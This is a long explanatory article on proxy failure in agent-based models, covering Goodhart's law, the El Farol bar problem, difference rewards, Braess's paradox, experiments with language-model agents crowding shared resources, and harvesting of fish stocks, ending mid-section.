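# Proxy failure in agent-based models: how agents that optimise a local measure move a system away from its intended outcome

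## Agent-based models, local measures and intended outcomes

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individual decision-makers, or agents. Each agent follows its own decision rule, and the group's outcome emerges from their interaction. Economists use these models to study markets, firms, banks and housing. Ecologists also use them and call them individual-based models.

A proxy is a measure, such as an exam score, used in place of a goal, such as learning, to guide decisions, rewards or selection. Proxy failure occurs when optimising the proxy or selecting on it makes it a worse guide to the goal, or moves the system further from the goal.

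Proxy failure can occur in agent-based models where each agent tries to improve a quantity it can see, such as its catch, payoff, measured risk or score, under a common rule meant to secure some outcome for the whole system. It occurs in runs where that outcome gets worse while the agents improve their own measures, or at least keep trying to.

### How an agent-based model works

Axtell and Farmer (2025) describe the usual parts of an agent-based model in their survey *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*. Each agent is a piece of software with its own data, such as an income or an inventory, and a decision rule, which may be as loose as "seek greater utility" or as specific as cutting prices by 5% when inventory passes a target level. The agents operate in an environment of prices, interest rates, social networks or physical space, and a schedule determines when each one acts.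 At each step of a run, the agents act on what they can observe, and their actions change what they and the others will observe at the next step. The modeller records the aggregate but normally writes no equation for it.

The best-known example in economics is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation from the 1960s, which he worked out with two kinds of coin on a chessboard before he had it put on a computer. In the version that Axtell and Farmer show, equal numbers of red and blue households live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. A household is content if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour, so it will accept being in a local minority. A discontented household moves to any site where it would be content. After enough moves, the grid fills with large blocks of a single colour, although no household wanted them.

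A textbook economic model would usually replace this population with one representative household or a few types, assume that they maximise something, and solve for an equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change. That works for many questions, and Axtell and Farmer see agent-based models mostly as a complement to it. It works less well when agents differ, learn and react to each other's reactions, because the equations soon become too hard to solve. Equilibrium analysis also tends to leave out how a system reaches equilibrium. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) lists the ability to follow transitions and crises, as well as steady states, among the distinguishing features of agent-based economics. This matters for proxies because, as John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, an equilibrium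 model can only show a proxy and its goal after they have finished diverging.

The modeller chooses how the agents make decisions. Agents can follow fixed rules or learn a policy from experience. *Economic World Model* (2026) notes that a language model can now also generate their decisions from a profile and a memory.

Axtell and Farmer call each run of an agent-based model a sufficiency theorem: if agents start in states $S$ and behave according to rules $B$, then after $N$ interactions they will be in states $S'$. So a run in which some rule empties a fishery shows that the rule is enough to empty it. It does not show that this rule emptied any real fishery, and different rules might have had the same effect. Most models also contain random draws, which makes a single run weak evidence, so modellers repeat the run many times and report the spread of results.

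Some agent-based models only illustrate a mechanism, others reproduce aggregate data, and a few fit the behaviour of individuals to detailed records, which Axtell and Farmer describe as an effort still in its infancy. Schelling's grid is of the first kind. Axtell and Farmer print it beside a census map of Buffalo, New York, and the two look strikingly similar, but that similarity is weak evidence about what caused the pattern in the city.

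### Goodhart's law and its relatives

In the early 1970s, central banks relied on equations that predicted how much money people would want to hold. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls from his years as an adviser at the Bank of England that these equations went wrong in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The equation that broke down worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He turned this observation into the best-known statement about proxies, Goodhart's law, in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

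A larger example soon followed in Britain, where the Thatcher government made a target for £M3, a broad measure of money, the centrepiece of its financial strategy. Banks were then under the "corset", a limit on the growth of their interest-bearing deposits, and had moved some of their business into channels that £M3 did not cover. The corset ended in the summer of 1980. The Bank of England expected the returning business to add a little over 2% to £M3 in a month, but it added nearly 5%. Incomes did not surge to match, because the old relation between £M3 and incomes had broken down in 1979. The episode fits the law but is not a clean test of it, because the target was not the only change. The government also abolished exchange controls in 1979.

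The most quoted version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities and draws on the work of Keith Hoskin. Her wording leaves out the reference to statistics, so it applies to any score.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) made the related claim that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart's. For example, an exam that drives teaching stops being informative about learning and also makes the teaching worse. There is some dispute over whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Campbell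 presented a version of his paper in May 1974, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably has precedence.

None of these authors gave a formal statement. Manheim and Garrabrant set out to separate the mechanisms that the slogans combine. They imagine a regulator whose goal $G(s)$ depends on the state $s$ of the world. The regulator cannot act on $G$ directly, so it observes a proxy $M(s)$ and allows only states in which $M(s)$ reaches a threshold $c$. Raising $c$ means optimising harder. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the relation between $M$ and $G$ can fail.

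In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. A school that admits the top scorers in an exam, for example, selects for lucky guessing as well as ability. If ability and luck are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, applicants who score four points above the mean are on average only two points above it in ability. Picking high scorers still raises the average ability of the school's intake, but by less than the scores suggest.

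The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes the system to values where the earlier relation between the local measure and the intended outcome no longer holds. Some wind gauges read too low when the wind exceeds their design limits, so anyone who judges storm damage from their highest readings will underestimate it.

In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the intended outcome. For example, a planner who knows that wind speed predicts the output of windmills builds many of them in the windiest valley, and they slow the wind.

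In the adversarial variant, other agents with their own goals respond to the regulator's choice of proxy. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which people supposedly collected by breeding cobras.

Only the regressional variant is unavoidable, since every inexact measure shows it to some degree. The adversarial variant arises most naturally in models where many agents follow a common rule. The word "adversarial" is too strong, though, because the agents only need goals that differ from the regulator's, not ill will towards it.

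### Failures among several agents

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extended the scheme to systems without a single regulator. In his definition, a multi-agent failure occurs when an agent that could do well in some circumstances acts in ways that hurt its own outcome because of what other agents do, whether or not malice is involved. He lists five failure modes, and the two that need no opponent are the most useful for what follows.

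One failure Manheim describes is accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system somewhere that none of them could have taken it alone. In one of his toy models, each agent sees and raises only its own variable $x_i$. Their shared goal equals $a + \sum x_i$ as long as the sum stays at or below a threshold $T$, and $a - \sum x_i$ beyond it. If $a = 10$, $T = 8$ and each agent contributes one unit, eight agents bring the goal to 18, but a ninth drops it to 1. No agent can see the total, so none has a reason to stop. Manheim compares this to overfishing across several regions, where each group watches its local fish while the population as a whole approaches collapse.

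Coordination failure is the other mode in which no agent intends harm. Agents with compatible goals waste resources competing with each other. Suppose that each agent's share of a fixed pot equals its own spending divided by total spending. If every agent doubles its spending, the shares stay the same and the extra money is wasted. Manheim mentions scientists who spend time applying for grants when they could have been doing research.

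His remaining modes do involve an opponent, who may exploit the blind spots in another agent's model of the world, feed it false or selected evidence, or tamper directly with its rewards or outputs. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, extend the point that failure doesn't require an opponent to large populations of AI agents, where each agent may pursue its own objective competently and the population as a whole can still be inefficient, biased or unstable.

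### A common notation

The models in the literature use many different symbols, and it helps to fix one set. There are $n$ agents. At each step agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, and the environment is in some state $s$. A group rule, which is the same for all, turns everybody's actions into payoffs, limits or survival: equal division of a pot, a capital requirement for banks, a tax schedule. Agent $i$ observes a local measure $m_i$ and looks for a change in $a_i$ that will raise it, usually taking the others' actions as they are. Meanwhile somebody, whether a designer, a regulator or the group itself, cares about an intended outcome $G$ for the whole. Both $m_i$ and $G$ depend on what everybody does and on the state:

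$$m_i = m_i(a_1, \dots, a_n, s), \qquad G = G(a_1, \dots, a_n, s).$$

The agent's search does not use $G$. Drift is a sustained movement of $G$ away from its target while the agents keep improving their local measures or trying to. This includes cases where they try and fail, as in a collapsing fishery where every boat works to raise its catch but every catch falls.

The search may also do no harm to $G$. In a system that engineers call factored, any change by one agent that raises its own reward also raises $G$. The general conditions for harm take more mathematics and are easier to state after some models have been introduced. Three different things can separate $m_i$ from $G$, and they are easy to confuse. The division here is for clarity only and does not come from the literature. A fishing village can illustrate all three.

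A measurement gap exists, even for an agent acting alone, when the measure leaves out or misstates part of the goal. The village council wants food for the winter and pays each boat by the number of fish it lands. A boat that changes to a finer net lands more fish, most of them too small to be worth eating. Its count rises while the winter store shrinks, and this would happen even if it were the only boat in the harbour.

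A side-effect gap occurs when the measure is accurate for the agent but omits how its action affects others. Suppose each boat's catch is weighed accurately, and this weight is exactly what its owner cares about. If one boat catches an extra tonne this year, fewer adult fish are left to spawn, which reduces the village's later catch by, say, five tonnes. If twenty boats share that loss equally, the owner gains a tonne and loses only a quarter of a tonne, and so keeps fishing.

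A perception gap occurs when an agent's estimate of its situation is out of date, too local or biased. Suppose the owners of a fishing fleet sincerely agree to stop fishing once half the stock is gone, but their only estimate of the stock is from a survey done three years ago, when the sea was full of fish. They fish well past the limit because they all believe there is plenty left.

Real cases mix these gaps, but in a model we can separate them by changing one thing and running it again. If the village has a single boat whose owner will fish there for decades, the side-effect gap closes because that owner bears the whole loss, but any error in the owner's count of the stock remains. If every owner instead knows the true size of the stock, only the perception gap closes. The gaps therefore need different remedies, and better information will not restrain an owner who already knows exactly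 how much the extra tonne harms the neighbours.

### Why pressure builds on an imperfect proxy

John and colleagues offer the most general account of how proxies fail, and they begin with an example from Hanoi. In 1902 the city's French administration, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. People handed in thousands of tails, but live rats without tails were soon seen in the city, and some residents had started to breed rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

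In their terms, the administration was the regulator, the residents were the agents, fewer rats was the goal, and tails were the proxy. The regulator could not have rewarded the goal directly, because nobody could count the rats continuously, and even a continuous count would not have shown whose effort had lowered the number. A regulator also cannot foresee every way people might respond. It has to rank its options consistently too, which pushes it towards a single scale.

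On this account, pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever agents face consequences that depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough for many causal paths to lead to the proxy without passing through the goal. Actions can serve the goal, the proxy, or both. The regulator rewards the proxy in the hope of getting more of the actions that serve both. The agents look for the easiest way to raise the proxy, and actions that raise nothing else are often easier. For example, the manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and they apparently tapped the same key repeatedly during lunch. Agents also put less effort into useful work that the proxy doesn't measure.

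Proxy failure can occur without any agent deliberately gaming the measure or understanding how it works. If high scorers replace low scorers and new variants appear at random, selection will eventually favour easy ways to score high. John and colleagues also hypothesise that greater complexity should make such shortcuts more likely, but they say this still needs a rigorous test. Agent-based models are a natural way to test it, since the modeller can add the shortcuts one at a time.

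This pressure does not always lead to collapse. John and colleagues chose the phrase "proxy failure" by analogy with "market failure", to mean a divergence between the proxy and the goal, and several things can limit that divergence. Where only relative performance counts, a proxy may inflate and stay informative because all the signals grow but their ranking stays the same. Some signals are hard to fake because the goal itself helps to cause them. A company whose bonus scheme ruins its profits will lose ground to competitors, so the market constrains the regulator as well as the agents. Where nothing constrains the regulator, as in some public institutions, the failure can last. Economists who model incentive contracts reach the related conclusion that the easier a measure is to distort, the weaker the reward on it should be, which helps to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

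### Whose goal fails

"Failure" presupposes a goal, and a goal presupposes somebody who has it. The rat breeders of Hanoi gained from the bounty, so it did not fail for them. The problem is harder for John and colleagues because their regulators include peahens choosing mates and circuits in the brain. A peahen need not consciously aim for fit chicks; biologists attribute that aim to her because it makes sense of her behaviour. John and colleagues also treat addiction as proxy failure, with the brain's reward signal as the proxy. But the reward circuit could equally be seen as working as it always does, with the failure existing only from the standpoint of the whole person, who has long-term plans. If one party's failure is another's success, it is unclear whether proxy failure is a fact about the system or a judgement made from one party's point of view.

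A modeller can meet this objection by stating $G$ as a formula before the run. In Schelling's grid, if $G$ is the number of content households, the model succeeds, since the moves leave more and more of them content, but if $G$ is the share of neighbouring pairs with different colours, the same run is a case of drift. Neither formula is the true one, but the reader can see which one the modeller used, and anyone who objects can substitute another and compute it from the same data. The formula cannot show that any actual person holds that goal. Evidence for that has to come from outside the model, from a statute or a stated policy, or from asking the villagers.

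Writing $G$ down also helps decide whether a tragedy of the commons counts as proxy failure. In such a tragedy, people who share a resource each take too much of it, and all end up poorer. If every boat owner wants only a large catch and watches only the catch, then each owner's measure matches that owner's goal. There is a conflict of interest and a side-effect gap, but no proxy, because nobody is using the catch to stand for anything else. It becomes proxy failure when the council hands out licences by size of catch because it assumes that big catches mean a prosperous village, or when owners who do care about the fish stock still base their decisions on their catches.

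Some researchers draw the line elsewhere. John and colleagues treat profit as a proxy for welfare across a whole market, so pollution, which harms third parties, counts as a proxy failure, and a tax on emissions counts as repairing the proxy. This is reasonable if one regards the market as a means of producing welfare, but less so if one sees only people trading for their own reasons. Manheim also includes overfishing, but because the fishers damage their own future catches.

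## Equal shares of a crowded resource: the El Farol bar problem

A resource can lose its value to crowding even if nobody uses it up. The El Farol bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, used to have Irish music on Thursday nights, and the evening was enjoyable only if the bar wasn't too full. The economist Brian Arthur built an agent-based model of this situation in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week 100 people decide whether to go. A person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and stays home if they expect more. They cannot talk to each other, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

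A forecast that everybody shares turns out wrong. If all 100 agents expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, while if they all expect a crowd, it stays empty. Arthur therefore wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as last week's number, the average of the last four weeks or the number from five weeks ago, and gave each agent a random handful. Every week an agent follows whichever of its rules has been the most accurate. Attendance varied from week to week, but its average settled at 60. To see why, suppose 70% of the rules in use forecast a crowd for a while. Only about 30 people turn up, which improves the record of the rules that forecast about 30, so more agents switch to them and attendance recovers.

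Average attendance does not drift in this model. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur wanted a simple problem to show economists how uncertainty and differences between agents arise by themselves. He was not looking for a remedy. Physicists took up the problem and made it more exact.

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the El Farol problem into the minority game. An odd number of agents choose between two options, and those on the less popular side win. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible sequence of the last $m$ results. With $m = 2$ there are four sequences and so $2^4 = 16$ strategies. Each agent holds a few strategies, drawn at random, and plays the one that would have won most often so far. The usual measure of waste is the variance of attendance divided by the number of agents, which is 1/4 if every agent chooses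 by coin flip.

de Cara, Pla and Guinea, in *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model*, ran the game with 101 agents holding two strategies each. When the agents remembered the last two results, they did worse than coin flips. With six results they did better, and with ten they did about as well as coin flips. A short memory allows so few strategies that many agents hold the same ones. Whenever one strategy has the best record, all its holders play it together, find themselves in the majority and lose. Agents who don't hold it do better. A strategy's past record is a proxy for its next result, and the agents spoil it by acting on it.

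de Cara and colleagues also changed the scoring. They credited a winning strategy with the size of the minority, which is largest when the two sides are nearly equal, so this should have favoured balance. It made attendance more spread out. Their explanation is that near-equal results now changed the scores by a lot, so the top strategy kept changing.

### Seven nights and 168 agents

Neither model gives a value to an overfull or half-empty bar, and without one it is hard to tell how much the crowding costs. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, supplied one. They worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and wanted to know what rewards to give many learning agents so that the whole system does well. In their version 168 agents each pick one of seven nights every week, and a night with $y$ visitors is worth

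$$\phi(y) = y\,e^{-y/6}.$$

The value of a night rises with attendance up to six visitors, where it is about 2.21, and then falls towards zero. The intended outcome $G$ is the sum of the values of the seven nights. The bar can comfortably hold six visitors a night, or 42 a week, but there are four times as many agents and none may stay at home. Unlike overfishing, crowding does no lasting damage, because every week starts afresh.

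The agents learn by trial and error. Each keeps seven numbers $E_1, \dots, E_7$, its estimates of the reward for each night. After attending night $k$ and receiving a reward $r$, it moves that one estimate part of the way towards $r$:

$$E_k \leftarrow E_k + \alpha\,(r - E_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The next week it picks night $k$ with a probability proportional to $e^{E_k/T}$. The "temperature" $T$ starts high, which makes the choice nearly random, and falls over time, so the agent increasingly picks the night with the highest estimate.

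Wolpert and colleagues kept this learning rule fixed and compared three rewards. Let $x_k$ be the number of agents who attend on night $k$. The first reward divides the value of a night equally among its visitors, so each receives $\phi(x_k)/x_k = e^{-x_k/6}$. The second gives every agent the total $G$ for all seven nights. The third, the difference reward (which they call the wonderful life utility), gives each agent $G$ minus what $G$ would be without that agent. Removing one visitor changes only the night that visitor attended, so the difference reward here is $\phi(x_k) - \phi(x_k - 1)$.

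Equal division works poorly, although it looks like the natural choice. Each agent's share falls with every extra visitor, so an agent always does best on the emptiest night. The agents therefore spread out evenly, with 24 on each night. A night with 24 visitors is worth $24e^{-4}$, or about 0.44, so the seven nights together are worth about 3.08.

A very uneven arrangement is worth far more. If six agents attend on each of six nights and the other 132 attend on the seventh, the six uncrowded nights are worth a total of $6 \times 2.207$, or about 13.24, and the crowded night is worth practically nothing.

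Under equal division this arrangement is unstable. An agent that leaves the crowd for a good night raises its own share from almost zero to $e^{-7/6}$, about 0.311. The six agents already there each see their share drop from 0.368 to 0.311, a combined loss of about 0.339. This loss exceeds the mover's gain, so $G$ falls by about 0.027. Others in the crowd have the same reason to move, and the good nights fill up. Once every night has 24 agents, each agent receives about 0.018 but lowers the total by about 0.058, roughly three times as much, and none can do better by changing nights.

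The simulations, which Wolpert and colleagues averaged over 50 runs, came out close to this calculation:

| Reward | Average weekly total around week 2,000 | Weeks to reach the best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 3.25 | never |
| Total for all nights | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 | about 200 |

Under the difference reward, attendance typically followed the uneven arrangement, with six agents on each of six nights and 132 on the remaining night. Under equal division, attendance was roughly uniform. The total under equal division is slightly above the 3.08 expected from a perfectly even split, probably because attendance is never perfectly even and, at these crowd levels, a quieter night gains more than a busier one loses.

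If all 168 agents had picked nights at random, the expected total would have been about 3.50. Learning under equal division therefore left the group slightly worse off than random choice, and Wolpert and colleagues report that the total worsened as the runs went on. The shares are accurate and each agent uses them sensibly, so this drift comes entirely from the side-effect gap.

In a second set of runs, only one night of the week had any value. Equal division drew too many agents to that night, which again reduced the total. The rule spread agents too evenly in the first set and crowded them together in the second because an agent's share leaves out how much its visit reduces what the other visitors get.

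### Rewards that add up to the goal

The individual shares in this model add up exactly to $G$, so a change that raised every agent's share would also raise $G$. But agents move one at a time, and a move can lower $G$ if the other agents together lose more than the moving agent gains.

Wolpert and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition. Let $a_i$ and $a_i'$ be two actions open to agent $i$, and let $a_{-i}$ be the actions of everybody else. The system is factored if, for every agent and every such pair,

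$$m_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge m_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

This condition applies to one agent's change at a time, regardless of how that change affects the other agents' rewards. The example of the agent leaving the crowd shows that equal division fails the condition. Giving every agent $G$ as its reward satisfies it trivially.

Yet agents who received $G$ took 6,500 weeks to find the best arrangement. An agent that changes nights sees its reward go up or down, but 167 others are changing nights too, and their choices affect the reward far more than its own choice does. $G$ lacks what Wolpert and colleagues call learnability, which is the reward's sensitivity to the agent's own behaviour divided by its sensitivity to everyone else's, a kind of signal-to-noise ratio. They estimate that the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable as the total in the bar problem.

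The difference reward is factored for a simple reason. Write it as

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_{-i}),$$

where the second term is the total with agent $i$ removed. That term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does. So when agent $i$ changes its action, $D_i$ and $G$ change by exactly the same amount. The subtraction also cancels much of what the other agents contribute, which is why the reward is easier to learn from. In the bar problem it cancels the other six nights completely.

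A crowd forms because an agent does less harm by joining a busier night, where there is less left to spoil. With 24 agents on every night, an agent's difference reward is about -0.058 if it stays and about -0.052 if it joins another night as the 25th visitor. Agents therefore start to crowd together, and the nights they leave recover. Once this uneven arrangement is in place, an agent in the crowd has a difference reward of almost exactly zero and would get -0.027 by moving to a good night. An agent on a good night gets 0.034, so neither has a reason to move.

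A factored system rules out a state in which one agent could help itself and the group by changing its action, but it does not guarantee the best state, since an improvement might need several agents to change together. A reward that makes the system factored also usually cannot have perfect learnability. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant that compares an agent's action with its average action instead of with its absence. This variant has higher learnability but is harder to compute.

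### What the difference reward costs

Someone has to write down $G$ and work out how each agent affects it. This is easy in the bar problem, because an agent only needs the formula for a night's value and the attendance on its own night. In most systems the effect of removing one agent spreads further, and the only exact way to find it is to rerun the same situation without that agent.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator that can calculate difference rewards. Eight agents (ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a randomly spreading fire on a 64-by-64 grid. At each step, the simulator replays the fire with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting. That agent's difference reward is the amount of burning it prevented. The average burn score, a capped measure of how long cells burn,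 was 26.6% when all agents shared one team reward and 20.9% with the difference reward. A cruder local reward, which counted the cells an agent treated in or beside the fire, did worse than the difference reward in all eight pairs of runs.

Most real systems can't be replayed, so engineers often train a neural network to estimate each agent's contribution. Moghaddasi checked four such networks against replays. The networks explained about 90% of the variation in the team's overall result, but their estimates of credit for individual actions were 9 to 42 times too large. Agents trained on such estimates did no better than agents trained on the shared reward. A difference reward can therefore bring back a measurement gap, because an estimate of the agent's effect is itself a proxy and may be a bad one.

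In the best arrangement, 36 agents have a pleasant evening and the 132 in the crowd have a worthless one. $G$ contains no term for how payoffs are distributed among agents, so the difference reward gives no weight to that either. As the temperature falls, the agents settle into fixed choices, and the same ones would tend to stay in the crowd. Rotating the good places would be much fairer, and each agent would average about 0.079 a week, more than four times the 0.018 that each gets from the even spread. But rotation needs a schedule or some other form of coordination, and a reward that only tracks $G$ will not produce it.

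This matters little for software. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, point out that designers of artificial agents have more freedom than antitrust regulators, because they can choose the agents' entire goals instead of adding penalties to existing ones. People who go to a bar already care about their own evening, so to give them the incentives of the difference reward, the bar would have to charge each visitor a toll equal to the harm they do to the others. At 24 visitors a night, that toll would be about 0.076, or four times what the evening is worth to each visitor.

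### A new road that slows everyone down

Roads and computer networks have the same problem. In Braess's paradox, adding a link to a network makes every trip through it slower or more costly. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) gives an example in which two highways connect two towns. Each highway has a stretch that jams easily, with a cost of $10x$ when $x$ travellers use it, and a long stretch with a cost of $50 + x$. The stretch that jams comes first on one highway and last on the other. If six travellers split evenly between the highways, each has a total cost of $30 + 53 = 83$.

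The authorities build a short road, with cost $10 + x$, from the end of the first highway's jam-prone stretch to the start of the second's. A traveller on the first highway who switches to it has a total cost of $30 + 11 + 40 = 81$, a saving of 2. The two travellers left on the first highway save 1 each, but the cost to each of the three on the second rises by 10, so the total for all six rises by 26. One of the travellers on the second highway can now save 1 by using the short road, and switches. Two travellers are then on each of the three routes, and nobody can save anything by switching. Everyone's cost is now 92, up from 83 before the road was built.

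Internet routers often behave like these travellers, since each sends its data along the path that currently has the lowest cost for that data. Wolpert and Tumer simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers and compared this shortest-path routing with routers that learned from an approximate difference reward. They report that costs per packet were up to 32% higher under shortest-path routing, though in one of their cases the costs were 8.35 and 5.93, a difference of 41%. Adding links often raised costs under shortest-path routing but rarely did so under the difference reward.

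The comparison favoured shortest-path routing because those routers had exact, current information about loads across the network. But Wolpert and Tumer also helped the learning routers, whose learning method was crude, by letting a version with full information make some of the decisions. The setting that controls this was one half in the main results. Without that help, the learning routers did about as well as shortest-path routing in one network and worse in another, because they could not estimate how to pursue their better goal.

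### AI agents that make the same choice

Arthur ended his analysis of the bar by asking readers what would happen if all the agents had the same set of forecasting rules. Many copies of one language model come close to that situation.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested groups of three or four language-model agents on a bar problem with one or two places. Larger models overfilled the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that each went at random with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents would have overfilled it in about 26% to 31% of rounds in the settings for which Mori and Johnson give figures.

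Part of that gap comes from the payoffs. An agent scored a point for going when there was room or for staying at home when the bar was too full, so staying at home when there was room counted as a loss. With three agents and one place, going and staying are equally good only if each of the others goes half the time, and agents who do that overfill the bar in half of all rounds. With four agents and two places, the same reasoning gives about 57%. The smaller models therefore did roughly what their rewards encouraged. The larger models did worse, although the models compared differed in more than size, and all of them are now old.

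In a larger experiment, language-model agents failed to act even in their own interests. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a GPT model choose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same message and switch. The average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush to the other road that never happened, and this continued for all 100 rounds. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by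 switching alone. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed near an even split.

The drivers all misjudge what the others will do in the same direction, which is a perception gap. Equal division in the bar is different because the agents pursue their shares competently and the side effects cause the damage.

In a second study by the same team, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, November 2026), the shared information was true and useful. Each of 16 agents had one computing job to send to one of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. A was down for the first two rounds, and the status report lagged by two rounds, so it still listed A as unavailable after the server had recovered. Jobs expired after four rounds. Telling agents that A might recover helped a good deal,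 and in one setting it cut missed deadlines from 61% to 7% for the model GPT-6 Luna.

The main test isolated the last decision. Nine jobs were left, and every agent saw the same correct record that A had just completed a request. Seven requests to A and two to B would have finished eight jobs. If all nine went to A, only six would finish and B would go unused. The agents could not communicate, so a fairer benchmark than eight is the highest average that nine independent agents can reach if each picks A with the same probability. That average is 7.40 jobs, when each picks A about 74% of the time.

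None of the five models reached it. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol finished 6.00 jobs on average and GPT-6 Luna finished 6.04, because they sent nearly every valid request to A. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most requests to the smaller server instead and finished 4.88.

Selfishness explains very little of this loss. If eight others choose A, a ninth agent who also chooses A has a two-in-three chance of success, while B would certainly process its job. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that agents who each looked after their own job, and correctly expected the others to do the same, would choose A 81% of the time and finish 7.29 jobs. Self-interest alone would therefore reduce the number of finished jobs by about 0.1, whereas the crowding reduced it by about 1.4. The agents were not told that nine jobs remained, which might explain the crowding, but giving Haiku and Luna that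 number did not remove it.

Agents with identical prompts have the same probability of choosing A, and if it is close to one, the whole group goes there. Ezaki and colleagues broke the symmetry by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, with no instruction about what to do with it. When all nine agents in a group got different numbers, Sol finished 7.25 jobs instead of 6.00, and Gemini 7.25 instead of 5.04. When all nine got the same number, Sol finished 5.12 and Gemini 5.50.

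The two conditions used the same prompts, distributed differently among the groups, so the agents were no better informed in one than in the other. They also barely changed how often they chose each server: Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A in one condition and 158 in the other. In a separate test, Sol always chose A when its number was below 0.7 and often chose B when it was above. Agents in a group therefore tend to choose the same server when they share one number, and split between the servers when they have nine different numbers.

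Random numbers did not help every model. Haiku kept choosing A whatever its number, and Luna hardly changed. An explicit rule that assigned low numbers to B and all others to A raised Haiku's result to 7.46 jobs. The number of agents that drew a low number still varied by chance, so some groups sent too many or too few jobs to B.

Whether the crowding does harm depends on how much room there is. When Ezaki and colleagues left only six jobs to finish, or allowed a second round before the deadline, Haiku's agents all still chose server A, and the group lost nothing.

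## Harvesting a shared stock on misleading local evidence

Economists call a fishery, a forest or a body of groundwater a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out of it, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for anyone else. If the resource regrows, what its users leave this year also determines how much they can take next year, and an overfished stock can take years to recover. Users therefore need to know how large the stock is, but often their only evidence is their own catch.

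### How much a stock can yield

The simplest model of regrowth is the logistic equation. Let $B$ be the biomass of fish, $K$ the largest biomass the waters can support, $r$ the growth rate of a small stock and $H$ the yearly harvest. Then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = rB\left(1 - \frac{B}{K}\right) - H.$$

The stock grows slowly when it is small, because few fish are breeding, and when it is close to $K$, because food and space run short. Growth is fastest at $B = K/2$, where it equals $rK/4$. This growth rate is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest the fleet can take every year without shrinking the stock. If $K$ is 1,000 tonnes and $r$ is 0.7 per year, the yield is 175 tonnes per year.

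Any smaller harvest is sustainable at two different stock sizes. A stock of 900 tonnes grows by 63 tonnes a year, and so does a stock of 100 tonnes. A fleet that lands a steady 63 tonnes may therefore be fishing an almost untouched stock or a severely depleted one. Whether a fixed catch is sustainable also depends on the starting stock. If the fleet takes 150 tonnes a year, a stock that starts above about 311 tonnes settles at 689 tonnes, but one that starts below 311 tonnes shrinks every year until it is gone.

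Carrella, Powers and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection sampling and agent-based models for data limited fisheries*, show that catch alone is weak evidence of a stock's condition. They simulated a million fisheries with logistic growth, random parameters and a fleet that expands when it makes profits and shrinks when it makes losses. On average, the stocks were at 41% of their unfished size. They then kept only the fisheries whose current catch was between 10,000 and 15,000 tonnes. The average for these 10,718 fisheries was still 41%, with one cluster of healthier stocks and another of depleted ones. In 3,435 of them, the fleet was also not making a profit and its catch rate had been higher ten years earlier. The average for this group was 11%.

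### When the catch rate hides the decline

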